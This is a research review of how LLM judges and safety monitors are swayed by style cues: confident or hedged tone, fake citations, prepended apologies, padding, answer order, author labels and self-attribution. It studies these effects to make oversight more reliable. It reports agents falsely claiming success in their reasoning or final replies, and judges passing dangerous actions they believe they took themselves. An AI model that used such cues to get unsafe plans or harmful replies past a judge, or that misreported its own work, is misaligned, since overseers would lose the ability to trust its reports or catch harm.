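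A pairwise test with 823 instances covered every combination of plain, strengthened and weakened answers, with results averaged over both answer orders. In another experiment, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers led judges to switch to a weaker model's answers in more than 30% of cases. Human judges went by whether the answer was correct and were not swayed by strengthening or weakening markers.

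The judges in this study were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the two Llama 3 models, all now old. Zhou and colleagues' test of confident tone includes some newer judges but uses different data. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) rewrote one of two summaries to sound more assertive and showed both to five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, 4% to 11% of verdicts moved towards the assertive summary. The shift grew to 8% to 14% when the judge first had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. It fell to 2% or less when the judge had to write down quoted evidence for each criterion before scoring.

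That last result is less impressive than it looks. On pairs of nearly equal summaries without any labels, the evidence-first prompt produced a tie 82 to 94% of the time, while the ordinary prompt produced almost none. Declaring a tie is an easy way to resist a cue, and a judge that must approve or reject a plan can't do that. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between their prompts may not replicate.

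Emotion has a larger effect than confidence in the tests of tone. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the better answer lost between 55 and 77 points with the 2026 judges when it was rewritten in an emotional tone, and the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. But one angry rewrite of a sum about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judge is told to consider helpfulness, and a person might well call that answer less helpful. The prompt accounts for 90% of the variation in whether the LLM judges changed their verdicts, so some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either those pairs are hard to judge or the rewrites changed more than the tone. These results are therefore a poor guide to how a confident word like "undoubtedly" would affect a safety verdict.

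### Reasons that are evidence and reasons that only accompany a conclusion

A stated reason is evidence if the judge can check it and the result bears on the conclusion. The steps of a calculation are evidence, because an error in one of them makes the answer less trustworthy. An agent that writes "after careful consideration, this order is best" gives the judge nothing to check. A good judge relies on a reason only after checking it, and ignores reasons that aren't evidence.

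CALM has a test of the first kind, which Ye and colleagues call fallacy oversight. A model damages the reasoning in the better answer but keeps its final result. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the verdict should then change, because the other answer is now better, so they counted the cases in which the judge still chose the damaged answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 35 more cases per hundred than expected by chance, GPT-4o in 1 more, and the five judges from 2026 in 2 to 10 more.

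These low rates are weak evidence about subtle mistakes, because the model was prompted to make the reasoning in the rewrites as convoluted and incorrect as possible. In one case it calculates the price of a pen by subtracting "the square root of a dragon's scale". That error is much easier to notice than the one in the server plan, where the agent's note about temporary files will be false by step 5.

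CALM also tests whether the judge's own step-by-step reasoning affects its accuracy. In one version the judge only compares the answers, and in the other it solves the problem first. Solving the problem first made most judges more accurate, but the gains varied. For example, GPT-4-Turbo improved by 0.7% and GLM-4 by 7%. The equivalent for a plan would be to have the judge work out the state of both disks after every step before reading the agent's notes. This may not work as well for a plan as for a sum, because predicting what a server will do may be harder.

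Two of Zhou and colleagues' tests come close to reasons of the second kind. One shows the better answer first, then the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it", then the worse answer, which now looks like the product of second thoughts. Although the phrase contains no argument, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.9% of its correct verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost only slightly more, 13.5%, even though it was nine times as susceptible to citations. It is unclear how much of these losses is random variation. The other test adds specific numbers and technical terms to the worse answer that do not support it. This misled GPT-3.5 Turbo in 45.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 1.7%.

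A judge's explanation may also play no part in producing its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues call this rationalization bias and tested for it with false labels. They had one model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither had better content. They told the judge that one was by a language model and the other by an older sentence-extraction program. In other versions they swapped the labels, replaced them with impressive but meaningless badges, or left them out. Because the texts stayed the same, any shift in the verdict or the explanation should come from the labels.

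Tapwal and colleagues found that, with an ordinary prompt, all the measured shifts in verdicts were towards the favoured label when the labels were in their original places. Almost none were when the labels were swapped. They interpret the second result as resistance to misleading labels. This is hard to accept because neither set of labels is more accurate when the texts have equal content, so a judge that trusts labels should follow both. Something other than the labels may have contributed to the shifts. Their measure is also a share of all shifts, so it can reach 100% even if very few verdicts changed.

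The judges' reactions to a correction are easier to interpret. After judging with swapped labels, they were told the true ones and could revise their verdicts. They changed between 76 and 85% of verdicts with the ordinary prompt, and between 5 and 22% with the evidence-first prompt. Some judges may have taken the correction itself as a hint to change their answer. Even so, if a judge comparing two equivalent texts usually reverses its verdict when told who wrote them, it is not basing that verdict on the texts.

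Tapwal and colleagues' evidence on the explanations is mixed. Even when the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations shifted towards the vocabulary of the displayed label, compared with 25 to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 10% or less for the other three judges. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). By their formula, this would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were close to opposites. That does not fit the values of 0.08 to 0.28 in their other tests, so the figure may measure something else.

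Ye and colleagues found both honest and misleading explanations. Judges that favoured an answer for its fake citation often gave the citation as a reason. Judges that scored an answer higher because of information that it had been revised never mentioned the revision. An employee who reads the judge's explanation of its verdict on the server plan could therefore catch an appeal to a useless handbook but miss an influence that the explanation leaves out.

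These experiments test broken reasoning, additions with no substance, and labels. None measures how often a judge accepts an author's plausible but false reason. Rationale deference of the kind the note beside step 5 could cause needs a separate test.

### When a cue is worth trusting

One might object that a judge who uses confidence or citations need not be irrational. If answers with citations are right more often than answers without, a citation is evidence, and ignoring it would make the judge worse. Suppose that citations accompany the better answer of a pair $r$ times as often as the worse one. When a citation appears on answer B, a rational judge should update its odds that A is better according to

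$$\text{odds after} = \frac{\text{odds before}}{r}.$$

If $r$ is 2, a judge that was 55% confident in A should drop to 38% and change its verdict, while one that was 95% confident should drop to about 90% and keep it. Rational use of a cue therefore changes close verdicts but not confident ones. Overturning a verdict that deserves 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1, would require $r$ to exceed 9.

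Typed decision models return probabilities, which allow a rough check of the objection. Over most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the models flipped 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 60% and only 3% of those above 90%, roughly as the objection predicts. However, emotional tone and citations on the better answer also flipped confident verdicts. For the citations, this would be rational only if they were more than nine times as common on worse answers as on better ones, or if the models were less reliable than their probabilities suggest. The models are sometimes less reliable than that. On one set of questions, Solar Decide gave its answers an average probability of 90%, but only 67% were right.

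Even the first condition is not absurd for these citations. In one of them, Nelson Mandela tells an interviewer that the last step of the process would be for the bird to leave its nest. An answer that invents such a quotation deserves suspicion. Lukassen and colleagues say that only a test with real citations could settle whether the judges are wrong to favor an answer less when it includes them.

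The other designs answer the objection with varying success. Zhou and colleagues count only cases in which the judge picked the better answer without the cue. But a judge that was only 55% confident in that answer may still change its mind rationally. Tapwal and colleagues give the judge two texts with the same content, so a label or a confident tone can't indicate a difference in quality. The drawback is that the judge then can't pick a worse text, whether it chooses by the label or by tossing a coin.

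Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence that judges can be wrong to penalize uncertainty, even if confidence predicts accuracy elsewhere. Their judges had the reference answer in the prompt and could compare the candidate's answer with it directly. The candidate's confidence adds nothing to that comparison, so a judge that rejects a correct answer because it begins with "I'm not sure" has made a mistake. The phrase "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but..." could be read as partly withdrawing the answer, which may explain some of the rejections, though human judges did not react that way.

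The judge of the server plan is in a similar position, since its prompt describes the disks and states that no other backup exists. If it can trace the six steps, it doesn't need to consider how confident the agent sounds. Otherwise it might rely on tone, which would be sensible only as long as confident agents propose safer plans. An agent can easily add "undoubtedly" to any plan, and training agents to win the judge's approval would teach them to do so whether or not the plan is safe.

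Hesitation is harder to dismiss, because in a plan it often comes with information about safety. "I think this clean-up is safe" differs from "this clean-up is safe" only in tone. "I have not checked whether anything else uses the scratch folder" shows that a check is missing, so a judge should grade the plan more strictly after reading it. A test of how tone affects the grading of plans therefore has to use only hedges of the first kind. If judges penalize even these empty hedges, as Llama-3-8B did, agents that express doubt will trigger false alarms, and agents that leave it out will get their plans approved more often.

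## Experiments on safety verdicts about single answers

Most of the experiments so far asked judges which answer was better or whether an answer was correct. A judge that looks for harm might be less sensitive to style, because a dangerous instruction stays dangerous whatever text surrounds it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, all released in 2023 or 2024.

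### Choosing the safer of two answers

Annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexual content and child sexual abuse. Five models answered them, which gave 2,303 pairs of answers. For each pair, the judge had to pick the safer answer or declare a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then made five kinds of change:

- They put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of an answer and left the rest alone.
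- They added a claim to follow Wikipedia and academic research, plus an invented source.
- They ended an answer with an offer to help with something else.
- They had Command R rewrite an answer at greater length without new information.
- They swapped the positions of the two answers.

They scored each change in two ways. In the copy test, the judge compares an answer with a changed copy of itself, so the right verdict is always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the changed copy wins minus the percentage it loses. In the model test, the judge compares answers from two different models, and the score is how many percentage points one model's win rate moves when all its answers receive the change. Each cell below gives the copy test score first and the model test score second. A positive number means the judge favoured the added feature or, for position, the first answer.

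| Judge | Apology | Position | Citation | Length | Offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +66 / +6 | +9 / +18 | −19 / 0 | +8 / 0 | +5 / +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 / +12 | +64 / +4 | +2 / −1 | +1 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / +1 | 0 / +13 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Command R | −49 / −8 | −36 / 0 | −48 / −8 | +8 / −1 | −4 / 0 |
| Mistral Large | +39 / +1 | 0 / −12 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
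| Mistral 8x7B | +40 / +5 | +1 / −1 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 | +2 / +2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 / +4 | −1 / −16 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −17 / −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 / +10 | −11 / −29 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 | +10 / +1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 / +15 | +5 / −4 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 | −14 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | +83 / +13 | 0 / −15 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +76 / +12 | +1 / −23 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 | +2 / 0 |

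The apology had the largest effect in the copy test. GPT-4 Turbo called the apologetic copy safer almost every time, although the rest of the text was identical. In the model test, position had the largest effect, moving win rates up or down by an average of 12 points, compared with 8 for the apology. Repeating the same comparisons moved win rates by at most 0.6 points, so random variation between runs can't explain effects of this size.

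The apology probably matters less in the model test because it rarely outweighs a clear difference in harm.

Position bias therefore affects judgments of safety as well as quality, and so does the penalty for invented citations that Lukassen and colleagues found in newer judges. Length had almost no effect in the model test, and in the copy test most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter version.

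### Larger judges and juries

Larger judges were not reliably more robust. In four of the five families, the smaller judge was more sensitive to apologies in the model test. But the smaller Llama, Command R and Mistral judges were less sensitive to position than the larger ones.

Agreement with people did not predict robustness either. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human annotators most often, in 71% of cases, yet strongly favoured apologetic copies. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement, 62%, and was the only judge practically unaffected by the apology in both tests.

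Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority wins. One jury had the larger models of each family and another had the smaller ones. The best jury had three members: Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Sonnet and Llama favour answers in opposite positions by similar amounts, so their errors partly cancel. This jury was much more robust than a typical single judge, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts. Sonnet and Llama both favour apologies, and together they can outvote Command R Plus. The result may somewhat overstate the jury's robustness, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose the three members using their scores on the same tests.

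### Cues that stand in for safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant think that the judges have learned which phrases usually accompany safe answers. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge that treats an apology as a sign of safety will be right about most ordinary answers without assessing the harm in them. It will be wrong when a harmful answer begins with an apology. A benchmark may not reveal this problem, because if 80% of its safe answers contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will often agree with the human labels.

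This explanation doesn't fit all of their results. They also chose citations and offers of help because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources and refusals often end with an offer. But the judges marked down answers with citations and mostly ignored the offers. Evidently, a phrase doesn't become a cue just because it often appears in safe answers.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) provides more direct evidence for refusal phrases. It studies guard models, which are trained specifically to give safety verdicts. Suppressing a few internal components of these models removed many of the errors that refusal phrases cause. The models remained about as good at recognising harmful answers and genuine refusals, so relying on the phrase seems partly separate from understanding it. Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable.

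These cues also affect verdicts on single answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Putting a short refusal before a harmful reply made GPT-4o-mini accept 19.9% of the replies it had previously rejected, although it changed only 0.5% of its verdicts when it judged the same replies again. The same refusal made Llama Guard 4, a guard model, accept 8.3%, and a preface about a university course made it accept 12.3%. Neither addition changed the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 or the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b more often than repetition alone did.

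Adding "I can't help with that" arguably changes what a reply says as well as its tone, so Zhou, Ye and colleagues report separately on additions that make no new claim, such as a disclaimer or moral commentary. These additions caused errors in only 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Both rates are still several times the jitter, but tone alone is clearly a much weaker cue than an explicit refusal. Some judges became stricter. Adding a disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, to catch harmful replies that it had missed.

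GPT-4o-mini did much better when the grading prompt told it to ignore tone and framing and grade only harmful content that someone could act on. The short refusal then caused errors in 1.7% of cases. The model could evidently detect the harm, but with the ordinary prompt the refusal sometimes determined its verdict.

Adding harmless text to an unsafe answer can make a judge accept it, even when the added text contains no refusal. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four guard models on 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers. When a long harmless answer was added after each one, the share of unsafe answers that WildGuard judged safe rose from 2% to 100%. That share rose from 12% to 24% for HarmBench's judge but fell from 50% to 28% for ShieldGemma. Much longer additions raised it to 94% for HarmBench's judge. Rewording an answer at greater length had little effect on the judges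 Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, but adding unrelated material can have a very large effect.

Eiras and colleagues also had a model rewrite the answers in other styles. Rewriting them as stories raised the false acceptance rate of HarmBench's judge from 12% to 36%, although human annotators gave the rewritten answers the same labels as before. Rewriting them as bullet points changed no judge's false acceptance rate by more than 2 percentage points, which is mildly reassuring for plans, since they are usually lists.

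None of these experiments used plans, so applying their results to plans is inference. A plan can include signs of caution that don't make it any safer. Suppose that, after moving the backup, the server plan included the step "Verify that the backup has arrived in the scratch folder." This is a real check and it would succeed, but two steps later the agent would still empty the folder and destroy the backup. A warning that deletions are permanent wouldn't help either if the agent then went ahead. A judge that has learned to associate warnings and checks with safe plans might still approve either version.

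Such cues are harder to study in plans than in answers because some checks make a plan safe, such as a listing step that stops the clean-up when it finds the backup. An experimenter would therefore need two similarly worded versions of the plan, both with a check, but only one with a check that can stop the deletion. A good judge would approve only that version.

Plans made of commands may be less vulnerable. In Zhou, Ye and colleagues' data, the short refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 on malware and hacking. They suggest that a framing sentence blends in better with prose than with code. With only 17 cases, though, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no changed verdicts even if the true rate were 15%.

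### When judges disagree about what is safe

Judges also agree more easily on obvious harms. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges answers to two groups of requests. One group concerned violence, crime and similar harms, and the other concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For English answers, alpha was 0.60 in the first group and −0.04 in the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it.

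The server plan is more like the advice, since nothing in its wording is offensive or obviously criminal. It also lacks a step, the check that could save the backup. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, they found that it often overlooked missing warnings, even though the prompt told it to look for them. If the same is true of plans, a judge might be better at spotting a reassuring step than a missing necessary one.

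### New facts and changed definitions

Giving all judges the same written policy could make them agree, but only if they apply it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges respond to new facts and changed definitions. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were guard models (Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b). In the main experiments, the judges assessed whether a user's request was unsafe. Further experiments included the model's answer.

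To test whether judges use new facts, annotators wrote 194 requests with slang or events from after July 2024, and a short note explaining each one. The notes raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well they find unsafe requests. GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Irrelevant notes made little difference. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, even relevant notes did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the regional terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words, which suggests that they use new information mainly where they don't already have a firm belief.

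For the second test, Alloula and colleagues changed the safety policy. Variant A classed all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Variant B classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts to follow these policies, but they changed only about 5%. Leaving out the original policy barely affected the judges' accuracy, so they had probably been using a definition of safety learned in training.

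Alloula and colleagues then kept the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 2" and "category 1". With these labels, the judges changed their verdicts under the new policies more than twice as often. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe cases and accuracy on unsafe cases, so guessing scores 50%. Sorry-Bench is a public set of answers to harmful requests, and its two variants change different categories.

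| Policy | Labels | Multilingual requests | Multilingual requests with answers | Sorry-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | safe/unsafe | 67.2% | 72.6% | 78.2% |
| Original | 1/2 | 68.1% | 70.8% | 78.1% |
| Variant A | safe/unsafe | 57.5% | 68.9% | 80.2% |
| Variant A | 1/2 | 68.1% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| Variant B | safe/unsafe | 54.1% | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Variant B | 1/2 | 55.9% | 49.4% | 76.9% |

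With variant A, the neutral labels restored all the accuracy lost on multilingual requests. The judges had understood the rules but did not apply them when the question was about safety. Other results were less consistent. On Sorry-Bench, accuracy was never lower under variant A than under the original policy. For multilingual answers under variant B, the neutral labels reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so a judge that changes more verdicts is not necessarily more accurate.

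Judges differed in how well they applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects, but Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse. Under the same policy, all the multilingual requests should have counted as safe, but Nemotron, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small general model, were wrong in at least 15% of cases. Error rates for the Claude models and Tiny Aya ranged up to 45%. Being a guard model therefore does not fully explain these failures. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whose training included applying written policies, was not among the judges that struggled. Among general models, GPT-5.2 was one of the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least.

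This rigidity may be partly deliberate, because a guard model that followed any new definition of safety would be easy to disable with a line in its prompt. But a company with unusual rules could wrongly believe that a judge is applying them when it is applying the model developer's policy.

For a plan, the facts about the setting matter as much as the policy. Emptying the scratch folder would be safe if another server held a copy of the backup. A judge with a firm belief that scratch folders contain nothing important might ignore the sentence in its prompt saying that no other backup exists. But judges may have weaker beliefs about file deletion than about sexual content or self-harm, and so might follow the description of the disks as readily as most of them followed the rule about ball sports. An experimenter could test this by keeping all six steps and changing only "no other backup exists"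 to "another server holds a current backup". The correct verdict would change from unsafe to safe, and a judge that gave the same verdict both times would not be using the description.

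## Experiments on judges of agents' action sequences

A judge of an agent's actions has to follow how each step affects the next. Researchers have mostly tested such judges on finished runs, where the judge can see the result of each action, though a few detectors grade complete plans. Some judges grade safety and others grade success or the quality of the work, so a bias in one kind of verdict may not appear in another.

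### The order of two trajectories

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used an LLM judge to train agents to act safely. The agent attempts a task four times, and the judge compares every pair of finished trajectories and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie. A trajectory earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring trajectories more likely. The order within each pair is random, but in one training run the judge favoured the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons and the second in about 40%.

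With a random order, an unbiased judge would pick each position about half the time. On Norman and colleagues' scale, 60% is a position bias of 0.10, which is slightly more than GPT-5.4 showed on MT-Bench. Suppose the judge picks the first trajectory regardless of content in a share $q$ of comparisons and decides the rest on content. Then

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = 0.6,$$

so $q$ is 0.2. Position would settle one comparison in five, and the worse trajectory would win about half of those.

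Agarwal and colleagues argue that this bias does not affect training in expectation, because every trajectory is equally likely to come first. Random ordering does prevent any trajectory from gaining an unfair advantage on average, but it turns the bias into noise, which partly averages out over many comparisons. An employee who asks a judge once to choose between two server plans does not get that averaging.

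The researchers accept the order effect because pairwise grading has an advantage for safety. Two trajectories can both end in a refusal even though one agent refused immediately and the other first followed a malicious instruction for several steps. A pointwise judge, which labels each trajectory "appropriate" or "inappropriate" separately, may miss the difference. Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks after training on pointwise verdicts, compared with 87% after training on pairwise ones.

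Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found much smaller order effects. Their judge compares finished coding sessions for quality, not safety, and gives a score $s$ for the advantage of the second session over the first. They ran the comparisons in both orders and separated two components:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}, \qquad \text{residual} = \frac{s(A,B) + s(B,A)}{2}.$$

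The effect depends on the agent and the residual on the position, much like $\theta$ and $\beta$ in BayesJudge. In the table, a negative score means the judge favoured the agent it saw first.

| Metric | Opus 4.7 first | Haiku 4.5 first | Residual | GLM-5.1 (A) first | GLM-5.1 (B) first | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End result | −0.39 | +0.35 | −0.02 | +0.19 | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Following instructions | −0.42 | +0.39 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
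| Avoidable failures | −0.43 | +0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pleasantness | −0.50 | +0.52 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Use of tools | −0.48 | +0.41 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

Opus 4.7 did better than Haiku 4.5 on all five metrics in both orders. The other comparison was between two sets of sessions by the same model, GLM-5.1, and the set that came first did very slightly better on the score for following instructions.

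Both results can be right, because position bias is strongest between candidates of similar quality. The tests on answers suggested this, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports it. Opus and Haiku were far apart in quality, and Podivilov and colleagues had switched off Haiku's thinking mode to widen the gap. Agarwal and colleagues' judge compares four attempts by one model at the same task, and these will often be about equally good.

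Order also hardly mattered for the two sets of GLM-5.1 sessions, so the gap in quality can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that the AgentLens judge also receives a separate review of each session and is prompted to rely mainly on these reviews, while Agarwal and colleagues' judge has to compare the trajectories directly.

The two studies also measure different things. AgentLens reports average scores, in which slight preferences have little effect and opposing ones cancel out. A count of winners gives slight and strong preferences equal weight. Podivilov and colleagues claim only that order is a secondary influence on their aggregate results, and they do not report how many individual verdicts changed.

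Two server plans that differ only in the order of their steps are more like four attempts by one agent than like Opus and Haiku. A judge that reads both plans together, without first reviewing each one separately, may therefore be closer to the 60/40 result.

### Longer trajectories

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes a direct test for verbosity bias in judges of trajectories. An experimenter takes a correct trajectory, adds redundant repeats of its steps, and counts how often the judge prefers the longer version. KC also defines eight other tests, with alterations such as a wrong argument or a call to an invented tool, but reports no results for any of the nine.

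All 800 of its verdicts are on text answers and come from one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The judge preferred answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English cases (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi cases (25%). These results don't measure how judges react to longer trajectories.

Even if someone ran the trajectory test, the results could be hard to interpret because repeating a step can itself cause harm. A judge may reject a trajectory with a second payment because of the extra charge, which would not show that the judge is unaffected by harmless padding.

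### Faults that the final reply hides

Some judges decide whether an agent did its job by reading only the user's request and the agent's final reply, without seeing the steps in between. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested how much such a judge misses.

He built a simulated customer-support desk with a written refund procedure. A script produced correct runs, and a program created 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types, each by making a single change to a correct run. The judge had to decide whether the agent had handled the case properly. This is closer to judging success than safety, but it also covers procedure. For example, refunding the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible counts as a fault.

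One judge saw only the request and the reply. A second judge saw every step of the finished run and had to check each one. Both used the same Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Mohammadi measured detection by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

$$\Delta = \text{flag rate on faulty runs} - \text{flag rate on their correct originals}.$$

Four of the six fault types leave the final reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge received identical text for the faulty and correct versions. It flagged both equally often, at rates from 34% to 76% depending on the fault type, which made its $\Delta$ zero. These rates only reflect how readily it flagged each kind of reply. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

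The judge that checked each step flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was good, $\Delta$ fell from 1.00 to 0.69, so the judge needed both the steps and an instruction to check them.

Yet the step-checking judge was poor at checking the agent's reply. In one fault type, the agent follows the procedure but adds an invented promise at the end. The judge caught one wording of this promise in all 8 cases, but caught the other three wordings in just 1 of 42 cases. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked the six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

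The step-checking judge also did worse on faults that arose naturally. Mohammadi had the same Qwen model act as the agent in 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. The sample is small, and one model served as both agent and judge.

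A judge can also have a high detection rate without distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones. In the main test, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, catching 99% of the faults but raising a false alarm on every correct run.

On the server, the agent's final report would give the amount of free space whether or not the backup had survived. A judge that saw only this report could not tell whether the backup was intact, while one that saw the plan would at least know the steps.

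### Showing the judge the agent's reasoning

Actions do not always reveal intent. An agent that opens a customer's file might be checking an address or looking for data to leak, and the judge may be able to tell which from the agent's written reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues gave their safety judge the complete trajectory, including the agent's thoughts. They report that this made training converge better and helped the judge attribute intent, but they give no figures. Better convergence does not necessarily make verdicts more accurate.

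Some indirect evidence suggests that the judge was useful. After training, Agarwal and colleagues tested the agents on malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt and scored the results with a program rather than an LLM. Qwen2.5-7B followed 42% of these instructions, down from 55% before training, and Qwen3-4B followed 29%, down from 46%. For Phi-4, which had been refusing many harmless tasks, the rate rose from 19% to 28%. The first two agents had learned more than how to score well with the judge, but the tests do not measure how much reading the agents' thoughts helped the judge.

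An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a judge. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) examines judges that decide whether a web agent's finished run succeeded. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. A GPT-4o judge repeated the claim in its own explanation and passed the run. *Gaming the Judge* provides experimental evidence that changing only the reasoning text, and not the actions, can make judges pass more failed web runs.

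Neither of these studies tested safety verdicts, and they do not contradict Agarwal and colleagues. A judge may have no better source for an agent's intent than the agent's own reasoning, though that reasoning may be wrong or incomplete. For facts about a website or a disk, the observations from a finished run are a better source. In the server example, "I am moving the backup to make room" would explain the purpose of step 3, while the note about temporary files is a claim about the disk.

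### When the agent judges its own action

An agent that reviews its own plan also judges reasons it wrote itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes judges more lenient. They had ten models rate the same actions in three formats. In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contained the action and asked for a rating. In the other two, the action was part of the model's own output, either in an earlier turn or in the same response as the rating.

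Some of the actions were code patches that nobody had yet accepted, which makes them closer to plans than finished runs are. The judge assessed whether a patch was correct, how risky it was, or whether to approve it. Other actions were steps in using a computer or sending email, which the judge rated for risk. The study therefore covers judgments of both success and safety.

Software tests show which patches work, so correctness ratings can be checked against them. Khullar and colleagues did this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in its earlier turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

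Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so raising the approval threshold would not fully solve the problem. Adding a point to every rating would have left AUROC unchanged, because it would not change which patch ranks higher.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if it had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a judge only on other models' work could therefore miss the bias. The pattern was less clear outside coding. In the tests of harmful computer use, ratings also shifted for actions the judge had not generated.

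The effect on safety verdicts could be large. In one setting, judges were five times as likely to approve a dangerous patch when it was presented as their own work. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias in ratings of risky code.

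Part of the shift in the computer-use ratings may have another cause, because the model rates a hypothetical action in the baseline but one it has apparently already taken in the other formats. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short interactions, not runs with many turns.

Merely telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect. A judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge itself, another model or no author. Labels naming the author did affect the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study, but those judges were choosing between two equivalent summaries, where even a slight preference can decide the verdict.

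Judges may favour their own model's work even in a new conversation. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of finished coding sessions, one by each model. The two judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18%, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in only 5%, each preferred the agent from the other family. Pleasantness, the most subjective of the five metrics, accounted for 11 of the 29 cases in which both judges favoured their own family.

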